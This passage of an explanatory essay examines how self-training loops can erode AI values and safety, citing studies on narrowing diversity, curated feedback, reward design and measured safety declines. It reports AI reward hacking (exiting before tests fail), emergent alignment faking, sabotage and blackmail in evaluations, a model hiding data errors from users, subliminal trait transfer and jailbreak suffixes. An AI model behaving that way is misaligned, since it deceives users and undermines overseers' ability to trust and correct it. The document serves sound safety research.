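where p is the response's probability, r its reward and J the average reward. Both methods beat the average by the same amount, but the more common one gets three times the boost because the model uses it three times as often. Following the rule exactly, the rarer method's share of correct solutions falls from 25% to about 11% by the time accuracy reaches 90%, and to about 4% at 99%. Chance losses like those in the table of word frequencies come on top of this.

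The Diplomacy formula, by contrast, multiplies the probability of both methods by the same factor because they have the same reward, so the rarer one keeps its 25% share. An anchor to a fixed starting model can therefore protect variety as well as conventions. In a real network, responses share weights, so neither result is exact.

Researchers usually look for this narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c are correct, the standard estimate is

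1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Imagine 100 problems. A starting model solves 80 of them on one attempt in ten and never solves the rest. After training, it solves 50 on nine attempts in ten and never solves the others. Its score for a single attempt has risen from 8% to 45%, but with a hundred attempts it has fallen from 80% to 50%. Training has made the model more dependable on fewer problems.

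Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. Models trained on verified rewards did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that the training mostly brings out reasoning the starting model already has. Liu, Diao and colleagues replied the same year with longer training on a wider range of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. Sullivan and Koller reconcile the two results by how new the task is to the model. If the model can already reach the answer, sharpening is the quickest way to earn a reward, but if it can't, it has to find something new. The Verus experiment described earlier fits this account, since the ten-attempt success rate rose only after the proposer added new problems.

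Answers in the American competition that DeepSeek used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A starting model's successes at very large k may therefore be partly luck, unless somebody also checks the reasoning. Pass@k also counts only the problems solved, so a model can get a perfect score with one method for each problem.

Training on outcomes does not always remove all variety. When R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each competition problem, its most common answer was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.9% for a single attempt. The two figures would have matched if every attempt at a problem had ended in the same answer.

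One remedy is to reward a group of k attempts whenever any of them succeeds. For a problem the model solves with probability p, this multiplies the usual pressure to improve by k(1 − p)^(k − 1). With eight attempts, the factor is about 3.8 for a problem the model solves one time in ten, and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training then concentrates on problems the model may lose the ability to solve, and does little to improve its success rate on the rest. The model may become less dependable on a single attempt, which is what most users get.

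This reward doesn't favour different methods on the same problem, and an anchor only preserves the mix that the starting model had. A developer who wants more variety than that has to reward it directly and define which differences count. For example, a program that compared text letter by letter would classify all the renamed near-copies in *CompassPlay* as new.

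## Where values enter a self-training loop

A model's wording, playing style and values can all drift while every answer stays correct. Values matter most when several answers pass the same check but treat people differently.

Suppose a self-training loop teaches a model to repair software. A shop's program crashes while exporting sales records because one record has an impossible date. The tests run the export on a file with a bad record, then check that the program finishes and that the good records come out intact. An honest repair skips the bad record and shows the user the message "1 record skipped, invalid date". A silent repair skips the record and shows nothing, so the accounts are missing a sale without anyone knowing. Both repairs pass the tests, and the executor's results are correct for both.

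### What each step can carry

| Step in the loop | What it can carry about what is true | What it can carry about what is good |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Facts, and how programs behave | What people praise, refuse and complain about |
| Choice of tasks | Which problems come up | Which problems are worth solving, and for whom |
| Gate | Whether a task is valid | What the developer forbids |
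| Reward from an executor | Whether a program passed | Only what somebody wrote into the tests |
| Human or model judge | What the judge knows | What the judge prefers |
| Written principles | Usually little | What their writers want, as a model interprets it |

Pretraining text determines how likely the model is to fix an error or hide it before the loop starts. Programmers have published plenty of code that hides errors, as well as reviews complaining about it. Suppose the model starts out writing the honest repair 70% of the time. If both kinds of repair passed the tests equally often, the test results wouldn't favor either one.

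The pass rates will probably differ a little, because the message needs extra code and extra code sometimes breaks. If 95% of honest repairs and 99% of silent ones pass, and each new model learns to reproduce the repairs that passed, the odds of an honest repair shrink by about 4% a round. After 50 rounds, the share of honest repairs has fallen from 70% to 23%, even though nobody chose this outcome and every test result was correct.

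The choice of tasks determines whether the problem comes up. In Absolute Zero, the solver works on small Python puzzles, so there is no user to mislead. A proposer rewarded for difficulty has no particular reason to write a task in which a shop loses data. Bug reports from real shops would include such cases, because people complain about lost data.

A gate can also reflect a value judgment, since someone had to decide which modules Absolute Zero's gate forbids. A gate for repairs could reject any program that catches an error and ignores it, but it would still accept one that writes the warning to a file nobody opens.

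The most direct remedy is a test that fails unless the message appears on the screen. Running that test in the executor enforces honesty in this one case, but a person first had to decide that the user ought to see the message.

A human judge who compares only the two screens might prefer the silent repair because it looks tidier, but one who reads the code or owns the shop probably wouldn't. A model judge has preferences from its own training, and repeated selection draws the solver towards them, as with any verifier. A developer can give the judge a written principle, such as "tell users about any data the program drops", but the judge still has to interpret it, for example by deciding whether recording the dropped data in a file nobody opens counts as telling users.

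### Information about values in a closed loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents can't keep training itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe. They represent human safety standards by a distribution π*, which gives each possible output the probability it ought to have. Let Θₜ be the weights of all the agents after round t, and Dₜ the data they generate and train on in that round. In an isolated system, human standards affect the next weights only through the current ones:

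π* → Θ₀ → D₁ → Θ₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ → …

This is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem about such chains. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), much as a photocopy of a photocopy can't show more of the original than the first copy does. In the agents' case,

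I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

so their weights never contain more information about human standards than they did at the start.

In their notation, Wang and colleagues treat π* as a single fixed distribution, but the mutual information between a constant and anything else is zero. The argument works if π* is instead one of many standards that people might have held, each of which would have led them to write different training text.

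A loop can be isolated from human values in this sense even if it runs every program it generates. The executor brings a great deal of information into the loop, but Python's output is the same whatever people think of silent repairs, so the inequality still applies in full. A fixed set of human-written tests can change this. If one of the tests requires the warning message, human standards influence every round through that test as well as through the current weights. This breaks the chain, so the inequality no longer applies.

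Even in a closed loop, the inequality rules out gaining information about human values but doesn't require losing any. A system that copied itself perfectly would satisfy it. A model can also have this information without acting on it. Suppose a model began complying wherever it used to refuse and refusing wherever it used to comply. It would behave terribly, but no information about human standards would be lost, because anyone who knew about the swap could reconstruct the original. Conversely, a model that responds safely nine times in ten could become safer by training on its own majority answers, without any new information.

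Wang and colleagues add assumptions about sampling and coverage to get from "no gain" to decay. A rare kind of response, like a rare word, may not appear in a round's N samples. They assume that if neither it nor anything similar appears, training cuts its probability by some fraction on average, apart from a small error term. A response that people consider important therefore tends to fade once the model produces it less than about once in N samples. Its lost probability goes either to unsafe responses or to other safe ones. They measure safety by the divergence KL(π*‖Pₜ), where Pₜ is the distribution that supplies the training data in round t, and argue that this divergence grows in both cases.

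This is a plausible account of how a loop could lose good behaviour, but it doesn't prove that safety and isolation are incompatible. It starts with a safe response that is already rare, and the theory doesn't imply that every loop reaches that point. It also covers only the rounds in which the response is missing, and in the table of word frequencies, the other rounds made up for those on average. Chance can also remove rare harmful responses as well as rare safe ones.

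The measure also counts a model as less safe when its responses become less varied. A model that met every dangerous request with the same polite refusal would harm nobody, but it would still diverge from a standard that allows many kinds of refusal.

Wang and colleagues also ran two closed systems for 20 rounds, with every agent based on Qwen3-8B. In one, a proposer and a solver trained each other through rewards. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. The team tested both systems with 50 harmful requests, using an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to get past refusals. They recorded how often the attack succeeded and rated the harm in the responses from 1 to 5. They also tested truthfulness with 817 questions.

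In the reward-trained system, the harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, the attacks succeeded more often and truthfulness fell. The memory system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness dropped faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that its summaries passed on and reinforced mistakes.

These results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The team reports no comparison system that received the same amount of training plus outside correction, so ordinary side effects of further training could explain the decline. The agents were also easy to attack from the start, with a score of 3.6 out of 5. The reward-trained system follows Dr. Zero, a method for training search agents, so it may have had access to outside text. The memory system's decline may come from what the agents reread rather than from changes in their weights.

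The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there developed a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and one posted what appeared to be a secret access key. These episodes show how agents can encourage each other. But a conversation on a website doesn't by itself retrain a model, so the episodes provide little evidence about self-training.

The remedies that Wang and colleagues propose include rule-based or human verifiers, regular comparison with the original model, outside data, a higher sampling temperature and deleting old memories. Their own inequality implies that neither raising the temperature nor deleting memories at random can add information about human values. A saved copy of the original model can restore information the agents have lost, but it can't supply any that the original lacked.

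### When people choose in every round

Asking people for their preferences in every round means the model no longer trains in isolation, but it creates a different problem. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people use image generators. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and future models may train on them.

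In their model, a curator sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is how highly the curator rates it. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r(x)) and rescales the results to add up to one. After t rounds,

pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)),

where p₀ is the first model. This is the formula for the anchored Diplomacy agents with λ equal to 1/t, so the anchor to the starting model weakens every round. Ferbach and colleagues draw the same comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's preferences.

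Even a very slight user preference for silent repairs can make them almost all of the output. Suppose users shown one repair of each kind pick the silent one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a rating difference of 0.1. If the two kinds are equally common at first and users choose from four repairs at a time, silent repairs account for about 68% of the output after ten rounds and 98% after fifty.

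Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r), where r is an output's rating, keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in rating, and rises faster when they differ more. In the end, the model produces only the output, or tied outputs, rated highest among those the first model could produce. The curators' preferences therefore determine which existing behaviour remains, but they can't introduce a correction that no model ever produces.

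The team illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 chosen ones, with a classifier's score standing in for human taste. When the score was the probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned, the classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A preference that seems neutral can therefore favour one group over another.

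Real data limits the drift. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average score rose and then levelled off. In theory, the model's distance from the real data also stays bounded if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates, the limit is a quarter.

The result also depends on who chooses. Ferbach and colleagues cite one set of image ratings where, according to its documentation, most raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A reward model trained on those ratings helped select synthetic pictures for a larger dataset. Ferbach and colleagues suspect that JourneyDB has a similar bias.

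### Curators who disagree, cheat or change their minds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data* assumes a single fixed preference. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the model to curators with different preferences and uses reference data to keep the loop stable.

A calculation with the same choice rule shows that a minority of curators can keep its preferred option in the output, but only if preferences are strong enough. Suppose 40% of curators favour honest repairs and 60% favour silent ones, and a random curator makes each choice from a large number of candidates. If every curator would choose their preferred kind 75% of the time when offered one of each, honest repairs settle at 30% of the output. If that rate is only 55%, honest repairs disappear. They persist only when the rate is above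 60%.

Some curators may also be malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10. With honest choices, the model produced more and more airplanes, which its simulated users liked best. Malicious choices disrupted this trend, and adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent this. The added photographs did bring the output closer to real images, but they contain no record of what these users wanted, so data that protects variety may do nothing to bring a model back toward what its users prefer.

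Models can also interfere with each other. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers several models that influence each other's training and whose users want different things. In this setting, selecting more strongly for the outputs a model's users prefer doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to their preferences.

All of this assumes that people's preferences stay fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets the two change together, which adds the risk that the preferences drift. Users who see only silent repairs may come to regard warnings as clutter, and their choices would then reinforce a preference the model helped create. Their judgments would still come from outside the model, but they'd be a weaker check on it. The paper proposes choosing the reference data, and how much of it to use, so that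 the loop settles into an acceptable state, which requires someone to decide what is acceptable.

### Rewards from measured outcomes

The silent repair is a good argument for the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton prefer to expert opinion. An expert who glances at the screen may approve the repair, but the missing sale could show up later in the accounts.

Silver and Sutton list many measurable signals in the world, including profit, exam results, "likes", pain and energy use. They accept that a system pursuing only one of these wouldn't reliably do what its users want, so they suggest a second neural network that turns the user's goal into a reward. If a user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust the combination. Training has two levels, with user feedback as the upper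 goal and measured signals as the lower one, so a small amount of human data could guide extensive learning from experience.

Silver and Sutton think this could make a system safer in some respects. People could correct a bad reward when they noticed its effects, before a system told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Real experiments also take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement. But they concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods, and that systems may be harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. They also concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

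Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the alignment of systems that learn from reward, replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal doesn't solve the main problem. Byrnes agrees that such systems will become powerful, but argues that they can maximise any of the suggested rewards in ways nobody wanted. For example, a step counter attached to a paint shaker records many steps that nobody took. If the reward includes the user's feedback, a sufficiently capable system can pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Programmers already face a simple version of the problem when a model replaces a program's tests with code that always reports success.

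Byrnes argues that letting a second network choose the reward doesn't help if every reward it can choose is dangerous. The system may also learn to pursue a goal that differs from the reward. People who avoid an addictive drug, for instance, forgo the reward it would give them. A programmer who had designed that reward would find their behaviour hard to predict.

The disagreement is mostly about whether people can keep correcting the system. Byrnes accepts that developers can switch off a misbehaving system, change the reward and try again, and expects this to work until a system plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing. Byrnes supports this with examples and an argument about planning, but does not prove that every possible reward fails. The worst examples require a far more capable system than one that repairs export programs.

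The silent repair causes trouble for the two-level proposal even without such planning. The user sees a successful export and reports being satisfied. If the missing sale comes to light months later, the user may never connect it with the repair. Correction by trial and error depends on people noticing the error, which this repair makes hard. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog essay, points out that Silver and Sutton don't explain which signal should take priority when two conflict. Here, a measure of completed exports would conflict with a measure of complete accounts.

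A commenter on Byrnes's Alignment Forum post suggests that developers may have to prevent this kind of cheating anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to remove flagrant cheating from current models, since developers can penalise it when they see it. Another commenter expects such fixes to work in the cases people test but fail in more extreme ones.

Silver now plans to develop agents in simulations, where researchers can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent ones, according to *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026). This would catch some bad behaviour early, but it doesn't resolve Byrnes's concern about a system that behaves well only while it expects correction. Sutton questions how much control people should seek. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he describes many calls for safety as "really calls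 for centralised control", which could stifle cooperation. His argument is about who should hold power over AI and leaves open which reward would make a system care about its users.

### How far human text supplies values

Byrnes's objection contains an argument for human text. Training directly turns what people wrote into model behaviour. For example, a language model trained on a page in which someone apologises becomes more likely to apologise in a similar situation. Because current language models inherit their tendencies from people, Byrnes thinks, with caveats, that their apparent kindness is some evidence of real kindness.

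A system that learns mainly from rewards could learn from a library exactly what people value and use this only to predict them. Byrnes describes a similar case, in which a person without social instincts watches someone queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue without already wanting some. Most people, unlike this observer, also feel a pull to do what others do, especially others they admire.

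If this is right, the way a loop uses human text matters as much as the amount. A loop like SPICE, which uses documents only as a source of questions, can learn many facts from human writing but little of the writers' attitudes. The model's values would then come mainly from its earlier pretraining, and later rewards could change them. Byrnes reports a small but growing amount of callous behaviour in language models as developers rely more on rewards for performance.

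Text alone doesn't settle what a model should value, either. Human writing contains both cruelty and kindness, so a model that imitates all of it has no single set of values to preserve. Silver and Sutton's point about outdated physics also applies to morality, since much European writing from 300 years ago treated slavery as ordinary. Running a program couldn't have corrected that. People changed their minds partly because they heard from those who had been enslaved, whose testimony was new human information that older books had mostly left out.

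Whether a loop could work out such corrections by itself depends on what moral claims are. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion argues that if there are objective moral truths, the ability to find and act on them matters more than the instincts a system starts with. A closed loop might then discover them by reasoning, as AlphaGo Zero discovered good moves from the rules of Go. Byrnes thinks that reasoning and observation supply only facts, and that every "ought" comes from social and moral instincts. On that view, either people have to supply the loop's values or designers have to build something like those instincts into the reward.

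People also disagree about which values to pass on. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton asks whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubts there are, but points out that parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton accepts teaching general principles, wants change to be voluntary, and expects each generation to develop values that seem strange to its parents.

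Valuing honesty doesn't fully determine what the export program should report. Most programmers would probably agree that a shop should be told about a missing sale. They would disagree about whether it wants a message for every duplicate record the program removes, and their published advice includes both "warn the user" and "don't bother the user". A model trained on that advice learns roughly how often people give each answer, which is a poor guide to what this particular shop wants.

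## What self-training has been measured to do to safety and values

The shop with the missing sale is an invented example. Since 2025, several teams have tested real models before and after self-training, mostly by sending them harmful requests and counting how often they comply. This measures only a small part of a model's values, since a model that refuses to write malware might still hide an error from a shopkeeper.

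### Absolute Zero's models before and after

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the published Absolute Zero models, which had practised only on their own Python puzzles, with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Three of the tests consist of harmful requests: 400 in HarmBench, 300 in HEx-PHI and about 21,300 in SALAD-Bench. A judge model decides whether each response is safe. RedCode-Gen measures the share of 160 malicious-code requests that a model refuses, and the team ran it only on the coder models. The table shows the percentage of safe responses or refusals before and after self-training.

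| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every figure fell. The smallest drop, 2.7 points on HEx-PHI, could be chance, but the drops on SALAD-Bench are far too large to be chance. The smaller coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and only one afterwards, although its practice puzzles contained nothing openly harmful. The team also reran the method on the two 7-billion-weight models, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety on HarmBench declined gradually over the 200 steps.

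These were base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, and about a third of their HarmBench responses were unsafe from the outset. Some of their safe responses may have been merely confused. If so, a model that got better at following instructions would look less safe even if its tendency to refuse harmful requests hadn't changed. This explanation fits the malicious-code results less well, because they count refusals. The team had no comparison model trained for as long on human-written problems, so the results can't show whether the self-written tasks caused the decline or any training with rewards would have.

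A short round of safety training afterwards raised the plain 7-billion-weight model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 safe responses the model had lost.

Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in safety in SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks built around its own recent failures. The share of risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. The share rose from 18% to 71% for phishing websites but fell from 44% to 13% for CAPTCHAs. When a user asked the trained agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media, it opened an image editor and started the task.

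An agent's refusals can also weaken without any change to its weights. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code at first, but only 54.4% once its prompt included strategies distilled from its own earlier coding work. Telling the agent to treat these notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became easier to attack after storing experience only from harmless tasks, and that they didn't recover. This kind of change is easier to undo than a change to the weights, because a developer can delete the notes.

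### An alarming line of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues reported a safety problem with Absolute Zero. At step 132 of training, while planning a new puzzle, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment" and said that self-improving systems still need oversight.

The model was the proposer, with instructions to write a puzzle that would serve as an IQ test and whose output would be hard to predict. The aim of outsmarting the solver is close to those instructions. The model added the contempt for humans itself, but the web text used to train language models contains many boastful villains it could have imitated.

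Zhao and colleagues mention several such instances but print only one. They don't report how often these remarks occurred or whether the untrained model wrote similar things under the same instructions. Without that comparison, the sample can't show that self-training changed the model's goals. If such remarks appeared once in a thousand puzzles, a researcher would need about 3,000 puzzles from the untrained model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The sample does show that an executor can't catch this kind of reasoning, because it runs only the finished program.

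### Repeating the measurements

Later studies have mostly found changes in the same direction. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) started with models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests, so its results don't depend on poorly behaved base models. After 500 steps of self-evolution, they refused 70% to 75%. Refusals fell in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and under two training methods. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which the rates levelled off. The paper warns that longer runs would probably do further damage, but rates that have levelled off are weak evidence for that.

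*SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with unchanged ones on tasks where pressure from users or the environment might lead to unsafe actions. The evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, or 32%, compared with 833, or 24%, for the unchanged ones. The benchmark is designed to find failures, so neither figure estimates how often agents fail in ordinary use. The closed agent society that Wang and colleagues tested also became less safe, but that test also lacked a comparison with equivalent training.

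The main null result comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, in which Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) examined six Qwen2.5 models trained with rewards for correct answers in mathematics or code. The models trained on existing problems, not ones they had written themselves. On 1,418 harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses was on average 3.2 percentage points lower after this training. It was about 25 points higher in two models trained to imitate worked solutions. They concluded that verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

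The results for individual models are less reassuring. Two of the six started from a mathematics model that gave harmful responses to about 60% of the prompts before training, and both improved considerably. Across the other four, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of about 2.4 percentage points. Only one increase was clearly larger than chance, a four-point rise in a 32-billion-weight model. The rate rose by 2.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B, one of Absolute Zero's starting models. Part of the decline in safety after self-play may therefore come from reward training in general, though the two studies used different tests.

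Cho and colleagues also give a theory of when safety should survive. They use the formula from the anchored Diplomacy agents, in which the best policy multiplies the probability of each way of answering by exp(g/β). Here g is its chance of earning the reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If w is this multiplier and s is the probability that an answer is safe, the change in average safety is

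Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and E is the average, both taken over the original model's answers. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The silent repair breaks that condition, because it passed 99% of the time and the honest repair only 95%. With β = 0.001, the value the team used for its largest model, the formula would favour the silent repair by a factor of exp(0.04/0.001), or more than 10^17. Real training stops long before this optimum, but a reward for correct answers preserves honesty only if honest answers are about as likely to pass as dishonest ones.

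### Traits that pass through correct data

A gate checks only particular properties of the data, so others can pass through it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an example they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then trained a student model on it. The student began to prefer cats too.

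The same kind of transfer occurred when a misaligned teacher (one with harmful tendencies) wrote out its reasoning on math problems and the student trained only on solutions with correct answers. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely related models. In a self-training loop they always do, because each round's model supplies the data for its successor. Filtering for correct answers therefore may not stop a trait from passing to the next round.

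Filtering fails because the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher prefers. No single number looks suspicious, but training on thousands of lists can move a related model's weights in the direction that produced those preferences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the effect disappears if training skips the places where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens.

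Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used 10,000 number lists per dataset and mostly tested Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer occurred when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It was strongest when that set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Llama 3.1 showed no effect even with LoRA.

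The effect also depended on the opening instructions. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in at most 13.1% when the test had no opening instructions.

Given these results, subliminal learning is a less general danger than it first appeared, especially for loops that update all of a model's weights. But a loop often uses the same instructions every round, and transfer was usually strongest when the instructions stayed the same. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The newer experiments tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so they don't show whether the transfer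 of a tendency to deceive would be equally fragile.

### When a model learns to cheat the checker

A loophole in the checker is a more direct danger. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used synthetic documents or instructions to teach a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on real coding exercises that it could exploit. One trick was to make the program exit and report success before any test could fail.

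The model learned to cheat, as expected, but its misbehaviour also spread to situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including code for the research project itself. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Three remedies worked. Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training also helped. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, left the loophole open but told the model during training that exploiting it was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour didn't spread beyond the cheating. One explanation is that cheating against the developer's wishes teaches the model that it is a system that deceives people, while permitted cheating doesn't.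 If so, the same programs and rewards can affect a model's values differently depending on a sentence of instructions that is never passed to the executor.

The study first taught the model the tricks and chose exercises where they would work, so it shows what cheating can lead to but not how often a model would discover the tricks during self-training. Absolute Zero's puzzles leave less room for this kind of cheating because the solver must match a program's actual output. Loops that reward a model for passing tests, as in the export-program example, are more vulnerable to it.

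### Teaching values with synthetic text

Developers can also train values into models deliberately, and much of the text they use for this is written by models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

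The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios that offered a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, but not like those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any chatbot training.

| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
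|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, several open models and others wrote the added documents, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from human texts about AI safety. Human writing about AI made the model do worse on this test, while synthetic text made it do better. This is evidence against the idea that human-written text is always the safer source of values, though people's ideas about good behaviour still shaped the synthetic stories.

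Two models received the same chatbot training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The one previously trained on added documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one without them. The added documents lowered average scores on general ability by at most four points. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the choices may show only what the model predicts an AI character would do.

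In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

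The team got much the same result from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude wrote the users' questions and the answers, then rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%. Training on text the model wrote could therefore instill values, but the benefit depended heavily on revising that text to match principles from outside the loop.

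In further experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on articles, discussions and stories about AI that follows the constitution. Claude wrote most of this material, though in an early experiment a base model wrote the stories after reading the constitution. Training on a large collection that emphasised positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of these texts resembled the test, so the models weren't just memorising the right answers.

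The improvement also survived later training that rewarded harmless behaviour, but those rewards pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The experiment didn't test whether the values would last through long training that rewarded only correct code. Kutasov and colleagues also say that these methods aren't enough to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks encourage cheating.

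### When the lessons don't carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to that test. The company trained two versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini, each on 340 million tokens of documents by Tice and colleagues, with one set showing AI behaving well and the other showing it behaving badly. A third version skipped this stage. All three then trained on reasoning, mainly with checkable rewards in mathematics and coding, and had no safety training.

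On the original two-option questions, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still did best and the one trained on text about badly behaved AI did worst, but the gap was smaller. On more realistic conversations, these two models did not differ consistently, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. The three had similar average scores on tasks where they acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the issue more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

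OpenAI's negative result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI used stories about which action an AI chose, while Anthropic used a wider range of documents about its constitution and followed them with other safety training. OpenAI also added its documents after pretraining and notes that adding them earlier, or adding more, might work better.

Some of Anthropic's value training also failed to carry over to new situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on situations like those in the test, its test score improved, but its misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit did not fall. Training on the advice dataset gave better results on that audit. Value training can therefore carry over, but a developer can't infer that it has from a good score on one test.

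Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor OpenAI followed the value training with self-play. An experimenter could test the effect of self-play directly by giving two copies of a model the same value training, then training one on puzzles it writes itself and the other on human-written problems for the same number of steps. The experimenter would measure honesty and refusals throughout, including on tasks unlike any in the value training. A third copy, with the same value training but nothing after it, would show how much each kind of further training had changed the model.
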